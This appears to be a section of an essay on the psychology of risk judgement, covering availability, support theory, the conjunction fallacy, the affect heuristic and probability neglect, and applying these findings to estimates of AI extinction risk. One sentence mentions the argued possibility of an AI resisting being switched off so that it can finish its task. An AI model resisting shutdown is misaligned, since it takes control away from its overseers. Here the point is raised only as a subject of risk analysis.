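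A probability should be given with the group it applies to and a time period. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of patient decision aids, recommends "every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" over "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%", because the shorter version doesn't say whose chance it is. The guide also allows percentages if the group and period are stated.

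Frequencies clearly help when people must combine several numbers. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) asked 48 doctors how likely it was that a patient with a positive test had the disease. About 10% of their answers were correct when the information was given in percentages, and 46% when it was given as counts of patients. For a single probability, this advantage mostly disappears, and the writer has to choose a format by the feeling it causes.

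*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* therefore suggests giving the same figure in more than one format, such as 5% and five out of every 100 people. It recommends frequencies for risks below 1%, where percentages need decimals, and warns against comparing "1 in x" figures with different denominators, since readers can easily mistake 1 in 200 for a bigger risk than 1 in 25. Still, "1 in x" is the most common numerical format for medical risks on the website of Britain's National Health Service, used in about 46% of the sentences that researchers examined.

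The evidence for these rules comes almost entirely from risks with a known rate, and they fit extinction estimates only in part. Writers can easily state both sides. For example, half the researchers who answered one question gave at least a 10% chance of permanent catastrophe from losing control of AI, and so at most a 90% chance of avoiding it. Writers can also state the period if the survey asked for one. But they can't honestly name a group. "10 in 100 patients" refers to patients somebody could count, so writing "10 in 100 worlds" would make a degree of belief look like a record of past disasters. A plain percentage is better for this kind of number, along with a clear statement of whose judgement it is.

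## How imagining an event makes it seem more likely

The plane comparison leads readers to picture boarding, and perhaps the crash, while the AI survey gives them a number. Experiments since the 1970s suggest that picturing an event can make people think it is more likely, even if they learn nothing new about it. But when an event is hard to imagine, trying to picture it can make it seem less likely, and extinction by AI is very hard to imagine.

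### From a picture to a probability

In 1973 Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people often judge how common or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind, a rule of thumb they called the *availability heuristic*. It usually works, because common things tend to be easier to remember, but it fails when examples are easy to remember for some other reason.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed this with words in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. Students had 60 seconds to list seven-letter words. Those looking for words ending in "ing" found 6.4 on average, and those looking for words with "n" as the second-last letter found 2.9, although every "ing" word also has "n" in that position. Other students estimated how many such words four pages of a novel would contain. Their median estimates were 13.4 for the "ing" words and 4.7 for the "n" words. The estimate for the smaller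 category was almost three times as high, apparently because "ing" makes words easier to recall.

In 1982, Kahneman and Tversky described the *simulation heuristic*, in which people judge an event that has never happened by how easily they can imagine it happening. In their best-known example, two men reach an airport half an hour late for different flights. One learns that his flight left on time, and the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. When asked who would be more upset, 96% of people chose the second man, because it is easier to imagine him catching his flight. The question was about regret, but Kahneman and Tversky thought that people judge probability in the same way.

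When imagining an event makes it seem more likely, the person has noticed how easily they pictured it and taken that ease as a sign that the event is likely. The mistake is in this inference, because the picture may have come easily for an unrelated reason, such as a film they saw last week.

If people rely on the feeling of ease, they should discount it when they have another explanation for it. In *The availability heuristic revisited*, 28 undergraduates recalled examples and then estimated frequencies. Those who believed that an irrelevant feature of the situation was helping their memory gave the lowest estimates, and those who believed it was hindering their memory gave the highest.

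That experiment was tiny, but many others have tested the same idea. In the usual design, people list either a few or many examples of something and then make a judgement about it. People who recalled twelve occasions when they were assertive rated themselves as *less* assertive than people who recalled twelve occasions when they were not, because twelve examples are hard to recall. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) pooled 263 such studies and found a medium-sized effect, of which up to a third might come from selective publication. The feeling of ease accounted for between a third and a half of the effect, so it is only part of the mechanism.

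### The experiments on imagining

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment run before the 1976 US presidential election, in which 97 students were asked to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought him more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Some students also had to explain the result they had imagined, but this made no further difference. Imagining the result was enough to make it seem more likely, although earlier researchers had attributed the effect to explaining it.

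The effect was less consistent in Carroll's other experiment, in which 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record. Imagining an event may have less influence when people have to produce a specific number, or the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect on the predicted record.

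Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found that people who imagined winning a contest, or being arrested for a crime, came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. The researchers then tried the method on homeowners in Arizona who could soon sign up for cable television. Some heard a description of its benefits, and others imagined themselves enjoying them. When the company later offered subscriptions, 47% of those who had imagined the benefits signed up, compared with 20% of those who had only heard about them. The two groups did not differ in how popular they expected cable television to become, so imagining had changed what people expected for themselves but not their forecast for everyone else. It may also have made them want the service more, and we can't tell from the number of subscriptions whether people signed up for that reason or because they had come to believe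 they would have cable.

These experiments all used events that are easy to picture. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) tested what happens when an event is hard to imagine. Students read about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some read that it caused familiar symptoms (low energy, muscle aches and severe headaches), while others read that it caused a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver. Half of each group also had to imagine having the disease for a few weeks.

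Students who imagined the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who only read about them. Trying to imagine the obscure symptoms had the opposite effect, apparently because students noticed how hard it was to picture an inflamed liver and concluded that they were unlikely to catch the disease.

This result may be the most relevant one for extinction estimates. A person who tries to imagine how software could kill everybody, and can't, may conclude that it is very improbable, even though the failure is stronger evidence about the person's knowledge than about the danger. The plane comparison avoids this problem by replacing something hard to picture with something everyone can picture. But it is uncertain whether the ease of picturing one event makes a different event seem more likely, because people in the experiments judged the probability of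 the same event they had imagined.

Sherman and colleagues cited six earlier papers in which an outcome seemed more likely after people had imagined or explained it. Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) describe later research in which people believed more strongly that an imagined event would happen if the image was good, came easily and fitted what they knew about their own lives. Extinction doesn't meet that last condition. During the Covid pandemic, researchers found that imagining a personalised scenario raised the perceived risk of infection for older adults in particular. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* reports that people's perception of the risk became more accurate when the researchers combined an imagined scenario with facts about the real risk.

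However, much of this support comes from new designs rather than exact replications of the original experiments, which used small groups. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size.

### Support theory: why a list of causes can raise an estimate

Unpacking an event means naming the separate ways in which it could happen. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains why this can change an estimate. Its main idea is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has a *support*, written s, which is the strength of the evidence that a person has in mind for it. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A is

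P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Support can come from data, such as a country's murder rate, or from an impression, such as how easily examples come to mind. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, use homicide as an illustration. "Homicide" and "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" cover exactly the same deaths, but the theory assumes that

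s(homicide) ≤ s(homicide by an acquaintance or a stranger) ≤ s(by an acquaintance) + s(by a stranger)

Listing the ways an event could happen can make it seem more likely, because the list may remind people of possibilities they would have overlooked, and it draws attention to those they already knew about.

Suppose a person estimating the risk of extinction has support of 1 for catastrophe and 19 for everything else. The estimate is 1/20, or 5%. Then somebody names three routes to catastrophe: an engineered disease, a war that AI systems start, and a slow loss of control over the economy. If each has support of 0.6, the total is 1.8 and the estimate becomes 1.8/20.8, or about 8.7%. The person has learned nothing about the world, except perhaps that these routes exist. The estimate rises this far only if the person weighs each route separately and adds them up. Someone who judges the list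 as a whole should end up between 5% and 8.7%.

Unpacking the alternatives has the opposite effect. If the same person also hears about several ways AI could go well, and support for "everything else" rises from 19 to 30, the estimate falls to 1.8/31.8, or 5.7%. This may be why the AI Impacts survey got lower answers when it listed good outcomes too.

Doctors are susceptible to this too. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had the same list with appendicitis and two more diseases added. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" a probability of 50%. Those with the long list gave the three added diseases and "none of the above" a combined 69%, although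 these cover the same possibilities. They also put the probability of gastroenteritis at 16%, compared with 31% among doctors with the short list.

Redelmeier and colleagues also asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: that he would die in hospital, die within a year of leaving, live between one and ten years, or live longer than that. Exactly one of these had to happen, but the average answers were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. The excess disappeared when there were only two possibilities. One group of medical students gave the same patient a 78% chance of surviving his hospital stay, and a separate group gave him a 21% chance of dying during it, for a total of 99%. So people underestimate possibilities that nobody has spelled out, rather than simply overestimating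 whatever a question is about.

The effect also influenced decisions. Medical students read about a woman with fever and a headache. 20% recommended a brain scan when the text mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, compared with 32% when it also listed four other diagnoses.

The doctors may have sensibly treated the question as evidence. A colleague who asks about a particular diagnosis presumably has a reason to, and the previous section gave cases where wording does carry information. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this may contribute. But they had told the heart attack experts that other physicians were judging other outcomes, so the question gave those experts little reason to think their outcome was likely.

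Koehler and colleagues told 115 people at Stanford about students who had each majored in one of four social sciences. They named one course each student had taken and asked how likely each major was. Only 7 of the 115 gave probabilities that added up to 100% or less. The totals were higher when the course suited any social scientist, such as statistics, than when it suited none of them, such as French literature. Evidence that fit every possibility made them all seem more likely, even though only one could be true. News of a big advance in AI might have the same effect, since it makes both disaster and utopian stories more believable.

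### When a list of causes lowers the estimate

Later experiments contradicted support theory's assumption that naming more possibilities can only add support. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that naming typical examples did not change the judged probability, while naming atypical ones lowered it. For example, people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" was less likely than death from "a disease".

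*Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) reports an earlier experiment by the same group that measured the size of the effect. In one question, 162 students read about Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some judged how likely it was that she hated "some types of pets", while others judged the same question with the wording "tarantulas or some other types of pets" or "horses or some other types of pets". Across all questions of this kind, the average answers were 56% with no example, 57% with a fitting example such as tarantulas and 45% with a poor one such as horses.

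Sloman and colleagues propose that people think of a category through a few typical members, and that the examples in a question can replace those members instead of adding to them. Someone who reads about horses pictures Sarah hating a horse, finds that unlikely, and doesn't think of tarantulas. Having the word in mind wasn't enough to cause this, since students who had memorised a list containing "horses" before judging the plain question still gave the usual 55%.

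Suppose that, in the worked example above, someone names only one strange route to extinction, such as a swarm of microscopic robots that eats the planet, and then adds "or some other way". If people picture this instead of more plausible routes and support falls from 1 to 0.5, the estimate drops from 5% to 2.6%. A campaigner who picks the most spectacular scenario could therefore make extinction seem less likely. An atypical example can still raise the estimate if people find it more convincing than the routes they would have thought of on their own.

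Varied examples also produced higher estimates than similar ones in four experiments with 1,115 people, reported by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*. Participants judged an Italian businessman more likely to visit "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city" than "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". The varied list probably brings more of Europe to mind.

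Detail also makes a description harder to take in. In *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) found in six studies that unpacking often made an event seem less likely, especially when people could easily have thought of the details themselves. Participants took the extra effort of reading as a sign that the event was unlikely, much like the students who struggled to imagine an inflamed liver.

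Giving a probability for each route to extinction may also make extinction seem less likely. Karmarkar (2022) cites earlier studies in which listing causes raised estimates for product failures, audit results and trial verdicts. But in Karmarkar's own experiments, people judged an outcome less likely after learning the probability of each path to it, even when they also knew the total. Each path is less probable than the whole, and the smaller numbers seem to lower people's overall impression. Ingendahl (2024) proposes a simpler explanation, that some people don't combine the probabilities correctly. Either way, "a 10% risk, made up of 4% from war, 3% from disease and 3% from loss of control" may sound smaller than "a 10% risk".

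The effect of unpacking is therefore hard to predict. When people judge each possibility separately, their estimates very reliably add up to more than 100%, even among professional options traders. Adding examples to a single question raises estimates less reliably. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski point out that even supporters of the theory had predicted that rise three times and found it twice.

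### The forecasters and the invasion of Poland

Unlike a list, a scenario usually describes in detail one way an event could happen, and this can lead people to make a logical error. Two things can't both happen more often than one of them does, because whenever both happen, that one happens too. Tversky and Kahneman called violating this rule the *conjunction fallacy*.

In July 1982 they tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations. The average was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion with the suspension, more than three times as high. (The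 averages are geometric means, which stop a few high answers from dominating.)

| Event in 1983 | Who judged it | Event alone | Event with a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of US-Soviet relations, with an invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption, with a sharp rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people, with an earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

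The smaller gap for oil fits the idea that mentioning a cause raises an event's judged probability most when people wouldn't have thought of that cause themselves. Anyone who imagines Americans using much less oil will think of high prices, but few of the forecasters who judged the suspension alone probably thought of Poland. A motive had a similar effect when students ranked possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman. They considered it more probable that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than that he had killed an employee. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that a motive raises the judged probability if it is plausible but not obvious. The reasons researchers give for why an AI might turn on its makers are often plausible but not obvious, for example that a system can't finish its task if somebody switches it off.

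Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so a common objection to such experiments doesn't apply. The objection is that people who see "suspension" next to "invasion and suspension" may take the first to mean a suspension *without* an invasion. The forecasters may have shifted towards answering an easier question, how likely a suspension would be *if* Russia invaded. Tversky and Kahneman think the answer to this question raises the estimate.

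People make the mistake less often when they can see that one group is part of the other. In one test, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. Of these students, 65% gave the second a higher figure. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made the mistake. Counts also help doctors interpret a positive test.

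The Istanbul result doesn't quite prove that scenarios inflate estimates, though it is often cited as proof. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which one was wrong. Perhaps the story about Poland made 0.47% too high, or perhaps the other group failed to think of a good reason for a suspension, which made 0.14% too low. Tversky and Kahneman allow for both. The same ambiguity affects the 2022 survey's medians of 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI in general.

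### What the details of a scenario do to its probability

Adding details can make a story more convincing, even though each one can only lower the probability that the whole story comes true. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The probability that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. With two more steps, it falls to 6.9%. Readers tend not to notice this decline. They find each step likely and conclude that the whole story is likely. Tversky and Kahneman report that people generally overestimate the probability that several things will all happen.

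But the 10.7% figure assumes that every step is equally uncertain. In many stories, the early steps make the later ones much more likely. If the first step has an 80% chance and each of the other nine has a 97% chance once the earlier steps have happened, the whole story has a 61% chance. Someone who multiplies the probabilities without adjusting each one for the steps before it will make almost any long story look impossible.

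A published scenario such as AI 2027, which describes the coming years in detail, contains far more than ten claims, and the chance that all of them come true is close to zero. Its defenders can reply that this hardly matters, because the scenario may be only one example of many possible paths. If there are 200 different paths to catastrophe and each has a probability of 0.05%, the total is 10%, even though each path is very unlikely on its own. Similarly, a driver's risk of having any accident this year is much higher than the risk of colliding with a green van outside the post office on 4 March.

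This is a good reply to someone who rejects the conclusion because the story is too specific, but it doesn't show that the bad paths have a high total probability. There are also countless detailed paths to a good future, each as improbable as the bad ones. We can't estimate the bad paths' total from a single sample, particularly if the author chose it because it makes a good story.

Tversky and Kahneman noticed that thinking in scenarios can also make people underestimate a danger. It is easy to tell a story in which a plan succeeds, because success needs a sequence of likely steps. When a careful plan fails, it is usually in one of many ways, each of them unlikely. If an aircraft has ten parts that each have an independent 2% chance of failing, and any one failure would bring it down, the chance of a crash is about 18%, even though a story about any particular failure would be hard to believe.

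So it matters a great deal whether AI catastrophe is more like the success of a plan or the failure of one. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treated it as a chain of six broad claims that must all be true, and multiplied their probabilities. Two of the claims were that people will be able to build sufficiently powerful systems by 2070 (65%) and that making them safe will be much harder than making them dangerous but attractive to use (40%). The product was about 5%, though he later raised his estimate to over 10%. His claims are broad enough to cover thousands of different stories, so the result is an estimate of their combined probability.

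Someone more pessimistic could build a chain for survival instead, in which humanity has to get, for example, five things right. With a 90% chance for each, the probability of getting all five right is 59%, which leaves a 41% chance of disaster. Both calculations are valid. They differ because Carlsmith's chain leads to catastrophe only if every step happens, while in the pessimist's version a single mistake is enough to cause it.

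## How feeling enters the judgement of risk

A disaster that is easy to picture is often frightening, and fear can make it seem more probable or change what a person does about it without changing their estimate. After hearing the plane comparison, one person might raise their extinction estimate from 5% to 15%, while another stays at 5% but begins to support a halt to AI development. The comparison has misled the first person if nothing in it justified the higher estimate, but the second may simply have understood for the first time how bad a 5% risk is.

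### When feeling changes the judged risk

Dangerous technologies that stay in use tend to be very useful, because governments would otherwise ban them. Yet people who rate a technology as risky usually rate its benefits as low. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) explains this by the *affect heuristic*, a shortcut in which people base both ratings on their overall good or bad feeling about something. Someone who likes mobile phones will then see large benefits and small risks without having looked into either.

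If people judge both risk and benefit by how they feel about something, they should tend to rate riskier things as less beneficial, especially when they have little time to consider the two separately. Finucane and colleagues asked 54 psychology students in Australia to rate 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and surfing. About half had five seconds for each rating, and the rest took as long as they liked. The average correlation between an item's risk and benefit ratings was −0.37 among the hurried students and −0.12 among the others, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfectly opposite one. For alcohol, it was −0.71 among the hurried students and close to zero among the others. But when the researchers compared each student's own ratings across the items, the difference was smaller. The average correlation was −0.45 with time pressure and −0.33 without it, a borderline result in such a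 small group.

Their other experiment gave over 200 students in Oregon short passages about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each passage covered only risks or only benefits. Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, and raised their rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage didn't mention any benefits. There were many exceptions to this tendency. The passages changed the targeted rating as intended only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases and the opposite way in 23%.

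Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with larger samples and again found a strong negative relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit. However, telling people that a technology had few benefits did not make it seem riskier. In the 2000 experiment, such passages had also failed for two of the three technologies. So a campaigner probably can't make AI seem more dangerous just by calling it useless. *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* (2020) reports the same negative relationship for everyday activities, and links its strength in each person to cognitive reflection, the habit of checking one's first answer.

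These experiments have two weaknesses as evidence about extinction estimates. Finucane and colleagues inferred the feeling from the ratings instead of measuring it. They also asked how *risky* things were, and a person can call something risky because it is likely to go wrong or because it would be terrible if it did.

Johnson and Tversky (1983), in *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk*, came closer to measuring probability. They gave people newspaper-style accounts of a death and then asked how many people die from various causes. Sad stories raised estimates for unrelated causes as much as for causes like the one described, while a happy story lowered them all. A general bad mood explains the increases better than examples coming to mind. If examples were the cause, a story about a fatal illness should have affected mainly the estimates for illness.

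Not every bad feeling has this effect. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues asked a national sample of Americans to dwell on either their fear or their anger about terrorism. The fear group rated future dangers as more likely than the anger group did (*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, 2003). The plane comparison could frighten readers who imagine the crash and anger those who think about companies racing to put everyone on board. That anger could lower their estimate of the danger while making them want to punish the companies.

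### When feeling changes the choice

Most theories of decision-making assume that people work out how good or bad each outcome would be and how likely it is, then combine the two. These theories count feelings only as predictions, such as the regret a person expects to have later. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001), in *Risk as Feelings*, argued that the dread people feel while thinking about a risk also affects what they do. When this dread conflicts with their own estimate of the danger, the dread often determines what they do. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, gives the example of people who refuse to fly after a crash while admitting that the risk is tiny.

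(The phrase "risk as feelings" also has a broader use. Slovic, Peters and colleagues (2005), in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, apply it to all fast, instinctive reactions to danger, as opposed to "risk as analysis".)

A person's dread of an outcome can change even when its probability doesn't. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that dread depends on how vividly the person imagines the outcome and how soon it might happen. A parachutist is usually more frightened at the open door than a week earlier, although the odds of an accident are the same.

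In the best-known study on this, *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked people how much they would pay to avoid a hypothetical experiment that carried some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. Other people were asked about a possible $20 penalty instead. They would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of it and $18 to avoid a 99% chance.

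If avoiding an almost certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about ten cents, so people offered about 70 times too much. Rottenstreich and Hsee favour the explanation that imagining a shock is just as unpleasant whatever its probability. On this account, any chance at all is enough to make people imagine the shock and feel most of the dread, so raising the chance from 1% to 99% adds little.

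*Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* also found support for this theory with pleasant outcomes. People preferred cash to a kiss from their favourite film star when the prize was certain, but preferred the kiss when they had only a 1% chance of winning. FORRT, a project that tracks replications, lists a large attempt from 2018 that found a tiny difference in the opposite direction. That attempt did not test the prices people would pay to avoid a shock, but it weakens the theory used to explain them.

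The shock prices also have a possible explanation that doesn't involve emotion. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010) argue in *Valuing Money and Things* that people can easily multiply $20 by 1%, while a shock has no number to multiply. People may therefore pay less attention to the probability of any outcome that isn't money, even a dull one. This seems to me a serious rival explanation, because the original comparison changed both how emotional the outcome was and whether it was money.

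### Probability neglect

Sunstein coined the term *probability neglect* for the habit of reacting to how bad an outcome is with little regard for how likely it is. He thinks strong emotion makes people respond to probability far less than they should, though he doesn't think they ignore it altogether.

In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (2010), Sunstein and Zeckhauser asked law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Harvard students whose question only mentioned cancer offered an average of $59 to remove a risk of 1 in a million and $241 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000. Those whose question described the cancer as gruesome and intensely painful offered $211 and $250, so they valued removing the smaller risk almost as much as removing one ten times greater. But the groups whose sizes are reported had fewer than 20 students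 each, so the result is only suggestive.

Anger may have a similar effect. Sunstein and Zeckhauser describe a study that compared radiation from nuclear waste, which a company imposes on its neighbours, with radiation from radon, a gas that seeps naturally into basements. The difference in outrage affected people's reactions about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk did.

Some of the evidence for probability neglect has other explanations. People offer more for flight insurance that covers only "terrorism" than for insurance that covers every cause of loss, including terrorism. Sunstein and Zeckhauser attribute this to the images and outrage the word arouses, but people may also not think of terrorism when they read "all causes", as support theory predicts. People also have trouble with small probabilities when nothing frightens them. Sunstein cites an experiment in which people offered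 about the same insurance premium for risks of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, perhaps because both seem "small".

Extinction estimates of 5% or 10% are not small in that sense, so the shock experiment is the closer parallel. It suggests that a frightened reader might react to a 1% chance of extinction almost as strongly as to a 10% chance. The question "Would you still board?" can't show whether this happens, because refusing is sensible at 10%, 1% and even 0.1%, so people who use the number and people who ignore it give the same answer. To tell them apart, one would have to ask how much they would give up to avoid the risk, for example in years of medical progress.

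Focusing on the worst case can be reasonable. Sunstein allows it as an exception in situations where nobody can assign a probability, and critics such as Shendruk would say that AI is one of them.

### Why extinction may arouse less feeling than a plane crash

In September 2026, soon after Hubinger's warning, the investment writer Joe Wiggins asked why people weren't more alarmed. In *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?* (2026), he imagined a new kind of nuclear power that was cheap and abundant but had a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years. He thought most people would hold off on using it. Yet similar claims about AI are now a normal part of public debate.

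Wiggins's explanation is that "nuclear" brings to mind bombs and meltdowns, while most people know AI as something that makes daily life a little easier. This fits the affect heuristic, in which people who like a technology tend to see less risk in it. He expects bland probabilities to have little effect until AI causes noticeable harm, such as a long power cut. He offers no data, and he mentions a simpler explanation for part of the puzzle: some people find the claims preposterous. Someone who thinks the real risk is one in a million has no reason to be frightened by another person's estimate of 10%.

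The size of the disaster may be part of the problem, because feelings barely grow with the number of victims. Desvousges and colleagues (1993), in *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*, asked people how much they would pay to keep birds from dying in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Presumably people pictured one oil-soaked bird and chose an amount based on how it made them feel.

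Hsee and Rottenstreich's *Music, pandas, and muggers* (2004) proposed that people value things either by calculation, which takes account of amounts, or by feeling, which mostly doesn't. FORRT's entry on the paper records a replication with mixed results. The replication again found that a gift's monetary value mattered less when the gift was music books than when it was cash, but the effect was very small.

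If the number of deaths doesn't affect how strongly people feel, eight billion deaths may upset them no more than 200 in a plane crash, and perhaps less if the crash is easier to picture. This is an inference, because none of these experiments compared a plane crash with extinction.

Researchers often add that one named person moves people more than a statistic does, which they call the *identifiable-victim effect*. In *Sympathy and Callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) found that people gave over twice as much to charity after reading about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, as after reading statistics about hunger in Africa. But when Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the work with about 1,000 people in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, they found essentially no difference. Lee and Feeley's (2016) review of earlier studies had already found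 an average correlation of only 0.05. The effect therefore poorly explains why people feel little about extinction. It also concerns sympathy for strangers, while the plane comparison relies on readers' fear for themselves.

Extinction would also end the human future, and most people don't seem to give this much weight unless something prompts them to. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. A large majority ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst. The researchers then asked that majority which step was worse, from no catastrophe to 80% or from 80% to 100%. Parfit thought it was the step to 100%, because humanity could recover from losing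 80% of its people but not from extinction.

The table gives the share of people who agreed with Parfit, among those who had ranked the outcomes in the obvious order.

| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Humans die, with no further comment | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| Humans become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Humans die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
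| Humans die, but any survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the deaths because they feel strongly for the victims. This makes the first step seem worse, since it kills four times as many people as the second. The zebra and sterility scenarios were meant to weaken this feeling, and more people who read them judged extinction uniquely bad, although the effect of sterility in the American sample could be chance. But the researchers did not measure the feeling. A reminder of the long-term consequences worked about as well, though it contained nothing to reduce sympathy for the dead, so part of the explanation may be that people hadn't thought about the future.

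The majority answer need not be an error, since someone who thinks morality concerns only people who exist, not those who might exist later, can give it after careful thought. Still, 86% of people who considered extinction risk the most important cause agreed with Parfit without any prompting. When they hear the word "extinction", they may think of a lost future, while the general public may think of a very large number of deaths.

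More recent evidence shows that a high estimate may have little effect on what people want done. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that Americans gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction within a century. When asked about extinction alone, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But another group, asked to rank eight issues, put it sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

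Coleman and colleagues also asked how probable extinction would have to be to deserve top priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. In a later experiment, some people first answered the same question about a danger to a city of one million. Their median threshold for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% among people who hadn't considered the city, seemingly because the comparison made them notice how much larger the world is. But they were no more willing to put extinction ahead of other problems. Ten to fifteen minutes of training in multiplying probabilities by consequences didn't change priorities either, although it lowered the median estimate of the probability of extinction from 12% to 5%.

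We would expect this if people attached little feeling to the percentages they stated. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations. People may think it more urgent to help those who are suffering now, or doubt that anyone knows how to reduce the risk of extinction.

### What the plane comparison adds

The plane scenario replaces a distant event that would happen to everyone with one that could happen to the reader this afternoon. Several of its features are likely to increase fear, but not all of them are necessarily reasons to raise the extinction estimate.

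| Feature | Effect on the estimate | Effect on the choice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader's own death | Probably small | Stronger wish to avoid the risk | Inferred |
| A familiar scene | May raise it | More dread | Tested for the event people imagine, not for a different event it stands for |
| A decision to make now | None expected | More dread, because the danger seems close | Proposed in *Risk as Feelings*, inferred for the plane |
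| No benefits mentioned | Uncertain | Refusing seems to cost nothing | Tests on other technologies gave mixed results |
| Companies put everyone on board | Anger may lower it | Stronger demand for action | Tested with terrorism and nuclear waste, inferred for AI |

Imagining their own death probably has little effect on readers' estimates of extinction risk, because people keep their personal expectations apart from their general forecasts. The Arizona homeowners who imagined having cable television became more eager to buy it, but did not expect it to be more popular. Similarly, a reader who imagines dying in a crash may become more anxious about AI without thinking extinction is any more likely.

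The comparison also states a probability, which is unusual for a frightening message. Sunstein and Zeckhauser observe that campaigners often describe tragic outcomes but rarely give the odds. Seeing the 10% may keep readers' estimates steady even as the story changes how they feel about the number.

An experiment could separate these effects by giving some people the survey result as a percentage and others the plane comparison. Both groups would then estimate the risk of extinction and the number of deaths from something unrelated, such as floods, and say how much they support restrictions on AI. If the plane comparison raised both estimates, the likely cause would be a bad mood of the kind Johnson and Tversky found. If it raised support for restrictions without changing either estimate, the fear would have changed what people wanted to do about the risk but not how large they thought it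 was.

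## Whether vivid messages and stories persuade

Advertisers, campaigners and journalists commonly assume that a vivid message persuades better than a dull one. The plane comparison relies on this assumption, since it adds a scene to a number that could have been given alone. But a message can hold people's attention, stir a feeling, or change what they believe, intend to do or actually do, and it may achieve one of these without the others. Most vividness experiments have measured attitudes (how favourably people view something) and intentions, so they are only indirect evidence about how a vivid message affects an extinction estimate.

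### What counts as vivid

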